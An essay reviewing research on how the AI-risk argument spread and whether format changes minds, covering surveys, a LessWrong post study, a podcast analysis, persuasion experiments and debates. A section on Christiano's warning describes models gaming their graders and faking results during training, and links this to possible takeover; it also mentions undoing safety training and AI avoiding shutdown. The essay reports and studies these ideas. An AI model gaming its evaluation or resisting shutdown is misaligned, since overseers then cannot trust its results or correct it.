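Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay had predicted a singularity by 2021, a date he later disowned, and in 2008 he was defending a takeoff of weeks or hours. Chalmers thought years was a reasonable guess for the later steps but chose a claim that was easier to defend. The argument therefore entered philosophy without the specific dates or the sudden takeoff. It kept its structure and its concern about what such machines would value, a subject on which Chalmers referred readers to the Singularity Institute's book-length text on Friendly AI.

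Szabo and others doubted that general intelligence exists, but Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't need it. It needs some ability, such as programming, his example, that makes its owner proportionately better at building systems with more of the same ability. That ability must also tend to bring other important abilities with it.

The argument's weak point is the word "proportionately". If each gain is half the size of the last, the process soon levels off, as in the sums Yudkowsky sketched for Horgan. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and Caplan later did too. But Chalmers thought it more likely that people or machines would decide not to continue.

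He gave less attention to machines that answer questions and have no goals of their own. He accepted that they might be safer in responsible hands and a useful first step, but he expected someone to build autonomous machines eventually, so he said no more about them. Karnofsky made the idea famous two years later.

By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries on the paper endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. These proportions are weak evidence of what philosophers in general think, because people who write for a symposium on the Singularity are usually interested in it already. The contributors included Bostrom, Hanson, Goertzel, Kurzweil and Shulman, who had all been part of the debate for years.

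Only three commentaries were mainly about how to make a singularity turn out well, and Hanson and Goertzel wrote two of those. Six were mainly about consciousness or personal identity. Overall, the commentaries focused less on the danger, which was Yudkowsky's reason for raising the subject, than on questions philosophers already worked on.

Chalmers had hoped that numbering the steps of his argument would force critics to say which one they rejected. A journal gave everyone the same text and plenty of time to respond. Three of the seven firm sceptics discussed his arguments in detail, but he complained that the other four expressed their doubts without really engaging with the arguments.

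### What reader surveys can show

LessWrong's 2023 survey of its readers had 558 respondents. Their median age was 29, 89% were male at birth, 57% worked in computing and half lived in the United States. A random sample of that size would usually be accurate to within about four percentage points, but these respondents chose to take part. If half of all readers came to the site through its old posts and half came after ChatGPT, and the first group was twice as likely to respond, the old posts would appear to have brought in 67% of readers, however many people took part.

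A survey also leaves out people who encountered the argument, found it weak and left, which makes it hard to compare formats. If a thousand people read the argument on a blog and another thousand heard it on the radio, the blog might produce ten times as many committed readers simply because it had a comment section to join. Salamon's listeners in Berkeley had no similar place to join after the show. The answers MIRI got from its larger donors have the same problem, because they exclude readers who enjoyed Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction but didn't donate.

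Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent AI alignment researchers also credit Yudkowsky's writings, including the fan fiction, with their decision to join the field, but it gives no count. According to the article, applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Those applicants became interested when anyone could use a capable chatbot, so the old posts can't be the main reason for the increase.

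Funding makes the routes harder to separate. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the causes where money and work do the most good, and donors close to it pay for much of the field. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and the main funder of Transformer), has spent more than $205 million on this area since January 2024. Someone might read the fan fiction at school, join an effective altruism group at university and then take a course that these donors fund. If a survey allowed only one answer, this person could truthfully choose any of the three.

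### LessWrong before and after ChatGPT

LessWrong posts allow a cleaner comparison, because the site worked in much the same way while the technology changed. Researchers collected 884 posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the year after. They read a few closely and noticed two ways of writing about danger. "Abstract" posts reasoned about a future superintelligence, often in the style of the paperclip example. "Tangible" posts discussed what people could do with existing systems, and one described how to undo an open model's safety training for less than $200.

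The researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used a program to measure how close each post was to them in meaning. By this measure, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. Three people sorted 40 of the posts by hand and agreed on the answers, which the program matched 85% of the time. If the program misclassified both kinds of post at the same rate, the true rise would be larger, from about 19% to 35%, because such errors shrink the measured difference.

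But most posts mixed the two kinds of danger, so the researchers preferred to place each post on a scale from −1 (abstract) to 1 (tangible). Among the posts that the program classified with reasonable confidence, the average moved by only 0.04. Because posts varied so little on this scale, that was about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The shift after GPT-4 was smaller, and GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so the effects of the two releases are hard to separate.

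This is some of the best evidence that technology changed the argument, since the format hardly changed. Its main weakness is that many newcomers joined in 2023, and they may have brought their own concerns while the older members went on writing as before. The researchers found that 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds, which would suggest that the older members had also changed what they wrote about. That figure is hard to believe as a share of all 454 authors, because they averaged fewer than two posts each and writing both kinds takes at least two. It probably leaves out people who posted only once.

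After ChatGPT's release, about 60% of the posts were still closer to the abstract kind. Members had begun to discuss new dangers but continued to discuss the old ones.

### Careers, prizes and forums

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues, 2024) examined institutions, because classifying posts can't explain why some readers build careers around an argument while others forget it. The paper called the people involved an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to a notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, it covered four activities: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

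The study illustrates the process with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. At each stage, the student meets people who already accept much of the argument. This is a plausible account of how an idea lasts after someone reads about it online, and it helps explain how a fairly small group influenced companies and governments. But the study describes the community without measuring how many people took this route. It also doesn't show whether the clubs and prizes persuaded people or whether people who already believed the argument set them up.

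A separate network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found few links between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes. Carrico would have recognised this division. But academics in neighbouring fields often ignore one another, so LessWrong may not have caused it.

When someone posted the abstract of Ahmed's study on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of which discussed whether the study was right. One reader complained about the large blocks of text and couldn't find the main point, and the person who had posted it apologised. The other comment suggested minor changes to the formatting of papers and abstracts on the site.

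Members of such a community can still disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to set aside other people's opinions and answer from their own understanding of the world. He heard more dissent from the standard story of an AI takeover than he had expected. Seventeen people are too few to show how common such dissent is, but a survey that let them defer to their colleagues might have missed it.

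### Eight years of one podcast

The largest study of spoken arguments covers the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, on which guests often talk for two or three hours. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 to find the points on which people disagree about AI.

Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, and a third compared the two summaries and produced a final version. The models then broke each final summary into "reasoning chains", each made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it. Each premise is a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. If a guest left out a premise that the argument needed, the models supplied it.

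This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI, of which 209 concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The researchers classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The figure was only 37% for jobs and 26% for AI companionship, so guests who sounded opposed on those subjects had often made compatible claims.

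The models then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. On existential risk, 40% of the roots were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. When Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy spoke on separate episodes, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They differed over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about much the same things in 2008.

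Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries that language models had also written, so their check would not have caught a summary that misrepresented the guest. For three quarters of the conclusions, the models had also supplied at least one premise that the guest never stated. One host chose all the guests, so the counts can't show how common an argument is among experts or the public.

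#### Which early objections return

Koçak and colleagues also grouped arguments that rely on the same mechanism. They found 38 mechanisms on the optimistic side, many of which closely resemble objections from the early debates. The matches in this table are approximate.

| Objection | Who raised a version of it earlier | Chains on the podcast | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence isn't close | Aaronson | 10 | 10 |
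| The danger comes from people, not from AI acting by itself | Lanier | 8 | 8 |
| A designed machine would lack the drives that evolution gave us | Stross | 6 | 5 |
| Other threats matter more | Horgan | 5 | 5 |
| People could oversee the machine or switch it off | Yudkowsky's opponents on the mailing lists | 4 | 4 |
| A truly intelligent machine wouldn't pursue one destructive goal | Horgan | 4 | 4 |
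| Self-improvement would run into bottlenecks | Hanson | 1 | 1 |
| Belief in AI doom resembles a religion | Horgan | 1 | 1 |

The figure in the last row is probably too low. The investor Marc Andreessen also compared untestable claims about AI doom to religion, but his argument seems to come under another heading, about claims that nobody can prove false.

The pessimists' arguments had changed less than one might expect. The most common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would protect itself and gather resources, much as Omohundro had said in 2008. Seven speakers worried that a few organisations or governments would use AI to control everyone else, a concern closer to Carrico's. Four described machines turning on their makers as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, although Yudkowsky had tried to keep such films out of the discussion.

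*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) provides a rough check on the list. It collects sceptical arguments from papers, articles and interviews, and sorts them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Its headings include the claims that AI is too distant to worry about, that we understand too little to prepare, that something else deserves priority and that the feared machine is impossible. Several rows of the table fit under these headings, which supports the view that the same objections keep coming back. But the catalogue was written to refute the objections, so it is a poor guide to how good they are. Yudkowsky also labelled each objection as a named error in his posts on absurdity and fiction.

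In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman objected that early safety work was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have published a great deal. Those publications show that people can work on the problem in advance, but not that the results will suit the machines that are eventually built. Littman was partly right, because some early research on AIs that prove theorems about their own code has turned out to suit neural networks badly.

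The other objection came from Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety himself. In 2019 he put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%, partly because he expected AI to fail in smaller ways first and people to learn from the failures. The reply in the catalogue is that this isn't necessarily true, which is correct but leaves open how likely it is. Shah's estimate also left about a 10% chance that things would go badly, which many people would consider a good reason to work on the problem.

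These collections are not fully independent of each other. Yampolskiy wrote one of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper, co-wrote the catalogue, and is one of the two speakers in the podcast study's main example. The same objections may recur across them partly because the same people keep answering them.

### From written goals to gamed rewards

In the early texts, a programmer writes a goal into a machine, such as painting cars green, and the danger is that it is the wrong goal. Chalmers doubted in 2010 that direct programming would be the route to AI and named machine learning as an alternative. The best-known warnings now start from machine learning. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia,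 November 2026) describes the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

During this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a person or another program grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose honest work passes 60% of the time, and faked results pass whenever the grader misses them. Training will then favour faking unless the grader catches more than 40% of the fakes. On a harder task, where honest work passes only 20% of the time, the grader has to catch more than 80%. Hard tasks are often the most difficult to check, so the pressure to cheat is likely to be greatest on tasks where people are least able to detect cheating.

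This version answers an objection to the older one. Goertzel had complained that nobody would build a mind at random, and the institute's supporters had little to say about how well-meaning developers would end up with an AI that had the wrong goals. Training on imperfect grades is a specific way for that to happen. The new version also doesn't require one AI to leap ahead in a few hours. Christiano was the leading defender of gradual takeoff, but a gradual takeoff can still begin soon and finish within a few years.

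The step from cheating to takeover is harder to defend. A student who cheats in an exam doesn't usually want to run the school, and a model that fakes a test result may have learned only a trick for that test. The argument holds only if the habit spreads, so that a model that has learned to deceive graders also resists people who try to correct it. Researchers can now test for this, which nobody could do in 2008, but tests of today's models can't show what much more capable ones will do.

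None of the 32 pessimistic mechanisms in the podcast study centres on models that game their training. The episodes go back to 2018, so the counts include guests who spoke before most of this evidence existed. Still, the counts suggest that the older argument, which has better stories, has spread much faster in conversation than the newer one.

Technology explains the change in the debate better than the early formats do. LessWrong's members began to write more about existing systems after ChatGPT, although the site and most of its rules stayed the same, and people could observe language models cheating only once those models existed. The early formats better explain who was ready to notice such behaviour. Christiano, who was working on MIRI's mathematical problems by 2013, later helped create the technology that changed the debate. He became a pioneer of training AI from human feedback,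 one of the methods he now worries about.

Many safety researchers post their findings on LessWrong because even the fastest conferences take about three months, and a newer model may be out by then. Transformer reports that in 2023 David Krueger, an AI researcher who later discussed gradual disempowerment with Robert Wright, wrote about why people in the field avoided the usual academic venues. One reason they gave him was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

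## Experiments on whether format changes minds

One commenter wouldn't watch Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue with Lanier, partly because he had a slow connection and partly because of research he recalled from the 1990s. In that research, mock juries judged most accurately from a written transcript, less accurately from an audio recording and least accurately from video. He couldn't find the reference. If he was right, people who watched the early debates were in a worse position to judge the arguments than people who read them.

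### Juries and transcripts

Such research exists, and some of it is older than he thought. *Juror Perceptions of Trial Testimony* (Williams, Farmer and colleagues, 1975) compared live testimony with colour video, black-and-white video, audio and transcripts. Two papers from 1996 are closer to the date he gave. *Evidential and Extralegal Factors in Juror Decisions* (Fishfader, Howells and colleagues, 1996) tested 102 mock jurors to see whether video re-creations affected their memory, emotions and awards of damages. *'MegaLab UK'* (Wiseman, 1996) reported a mass experiment on whether the public spots lies better on television, on the radio or in the press. That experiment used the three formats he remembered but had no jury, so he may have merged two memories.

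The best support for his claim came after he made it. Jurors should trust an eyewitness less if the witness saw the crime badly. *Persuasiveness and Sensitivity to Witnessing Conditions Depend on How Testimony is Presented* (2021) found that format made little difference to guilty verdicts when the witness had a good view. When the view was poor, people who watched or heard the testimony convicted more often than people who read a transcript or summary. Readers were therefore better at discounting weak evidence. He remembered audio falling between video and text, but the experiment did not clearly show that. Earlier studies of whether jurors can judge eyewitnesses had contradicted one another, so Hicks pooled them before running a new test in a 2017 dissertation, *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors*.

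Bild, Redman and colleagues (2023), in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, found that poor audio led people to rate witnesses less favourably and give their evidence less weight. Early Bloggingheads speakers talked by telephone in front of webcams, so a bad line could have made one of them seem less credible for reasons unrelated to their argument.

In these experiments, the researchers know how well the witness could see, so they can tell which jurors judged better. Experiments on persuasion can show whether a format changes people's minds about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but not whether their new opinions are better, because nobody knows the true probability.

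### Video against text

Two older experiments by the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly suggest that the effect of format depends on the message and the speaker. In 1976 they found that a difficult message was more persuasive in writing and an easy one more persuasive on video. In 1983 they found that a likeable speaker was more persuasive on video or audio than in print, while an unlikeable one was more persuasive in print. Lanier's point was difficult and most of his viewers disliked him, so both findings suggest he would have been more persuasive in writing.

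Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, called the research outside politics inconclusive and ran a much larger test. They tested 7,609 Americans with a selection from 72 clips, which were political advertisements in the first study and popular YouTube videos about Covid-19 in the second. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a detailed transcript that also described the visuals, or see nothing.

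People who watched the clip were more likely to believe its events had really happened, by just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Video had a much smaller advantage in persuading them to agree with the message, at 0.08 standard deviations in the first study and 0.11 in the second. A change of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Reading the transcript instead of seeing nothing had about as large an effect.

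The larger effect hardly matters for Bloggingheads, since nobody doubted that Lanier had said those things. The smaller effect is relevant, but the estimate may be too high because the transcript of an advertisement reads clumsily, and a proper article might persuade more people. The clips were also short, so they can't show how an hour of argument affects viewers.

In a remark to Gizmodo reproduced by MIT News, David Rand, one of the researchers, also suggested that videos may catch more people's attention as they scroll, and so reach a wider audience without being more persuasive. The same could be true of podcasts.

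### Which arguments about AI move people

Randomised tests of the AI risk argument itself mostly compare different messages in the same format. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in 2024. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

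According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% of people in the main poll raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. If those shares apply to all 500 people, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. One of the eleven "arguments" was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it came third from last at raising their estimates, so people may call an argument compelling without learning much from it.

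The first, much smaller poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. They didn't randomly assign people to the two versions within one poll, so this is only a hint that whether an opponent gets to speak may matter more than whether the audience reads or watches. Readers of a post in the Sequences could skip the objections in the comments, while in a diavlog the objections took up about half the time.

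Which danger a message describes also matters. In 2011 torekp wanted National Public Radio's audience to hear about unemployment before superintelligence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for that approach. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the lowest-ranked ones fail to persuade. The researchers work in advocacy and wanted to know what would get people to sign petitions or contact their representatives, which is a different aim from getting someone to believe a five-step argument.

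Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of Carrico's complaint. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about present harms than catastrophic risks, and headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms. This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers, but it doesn't settle whether a government or foundation with a fixed budget gets distracted.

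#### Experts and newcomers

The early audiences knew far more about computers than the average American. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Field found no significant difference in how the readings changed people's views.

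Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would take roughly 1,600 people in each. Field's result therefore rules out a dramatic change in views but not a small one.

In the same survey, 35% of the experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers ways of supervising AI more capable than people, 15% agreed. Reading the safety literature may have changed their minds, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it.

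Newcomers may be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and others, before the audience asked questions. Of all the experiments, this one most closely resembles Salamon's evening with *Philosophy Talk*.

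Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the risk, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answers he wants. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, so nobody knows whether or how their views changed. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains why the average was above 50% before anyone spoke.

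### The Munk Debate and how to read a swing

On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a public debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Beforehand, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds.

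The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. The final figure in the video is 61% in favour. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a smaller swing of three points against the motion, which would leave 64% in favour, and lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners.

A swing like this can happen without any persuasion, because the larger side has more people to lose. Suppose one voter in ten on each side switches for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Of every 100 voters, 6.7 leave the majority and 3.3 join it, so support falls from 67% to 63.6%, a slightly larger swing than the organisers reported. Hanson observed after the Jane Street vote that contrarians usually "win" such votes, and this may be part of the reason.

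The email vote adds another problem, because supporters and opponents may reply at different rates. If 70% of the motion's supporters and 80% of its opponents replied, measured support would drop from 67% to 64% even if nobody had changed their mind. Some people may also vote tactically, opposing their own side at first so that they seem to have been persuaded later.

The swing can be small even when many people change their minds. In a post dated June 28, 2023, Munk Debates relayed a news report that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But if 20% had switched against the motion and 17% had switched in favour, the swing would still be three points. To show how many people switched, the organisers would have to match each person's two votes and publish the number who switched in each direction. A second group that voted twice without hearing the debate would show how many people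 switch anyway.

In the comments on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post, one viewer thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mainly because those two had told him only things he already knew and agreed with. That is a sensible way to respond to a debate, but a yes-or-no vote wouldn't record the change unless he switched his answer.

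Bengio commented to correct the post, which had treated his figure of 10 to 50% as the probability of a catastrophe. He had meant the probability of superhuman AI, and the figure came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers. A listener who didn't read the comments could easily have gone on repeating the mistake.

### Eight weeks of argument

An evening may be too short to change minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, both far longer than a diavlog.

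The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Many participants said their changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard.

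The organisers doubted that misunderstanding explained the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. But one reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

The two groups also disagreed less about AI than the estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and the median worried participant expected it in 2045.

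The disagreement stemmed from different views of what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Hanson had raised the problem of long chains of reasoning in a 2007 comment, and eight weeks of structured discussion did not resolve it.

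Readers disagreed about the results. One argued that if a complicated argument can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to rely on. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue in several steps, while a sceptic can point to history. Both points are fair, but the second explains why the argument is long without making it more reliable.

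Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its main limits are its small size and the choice of participants. The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the participants who were worried about AI risk. People with less settled views might have changed their views more.

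The participants did name evidence that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would show by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their views.

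### Applying this to the early dialogues

If these results carry over to the AI risk debate, putting Yudkowsky on video instead of in print made little difference to how many people he persuaded. Who the audience was and whether they had heard the argument before mattered more. Hanson and Yudkowsky's failure to agree after months of posts would also look normal, so it would be no reason to blame blogs.

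But most of these experiments measured the average effect of a few minutes' exposure on people who hadn't asked for it. The early audiences were small, unusually expert and there by choice, and many of them kept reading for years. An average can also obscure large changes in a few people, which mattered most to the movement. Suppose a dialogue raised one viewer in 1,000's estimate of the risk by 50 percentage points and didn't affect the rest. The average would rise by 0.05 points, too little for any of these studies to detect. If 20,000 people watched, the dialogue would still have produced 20 converts, enough to staff an institute the size Yudkowsky was trying to build.

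A direct test would be cheap because the dialogues with Aaronson and Pigliucci survive as both recordings and transcripts. A researcher could randomly assign people to the recording or the transcript, then ask them what each speaker had argued and who they thought was right.
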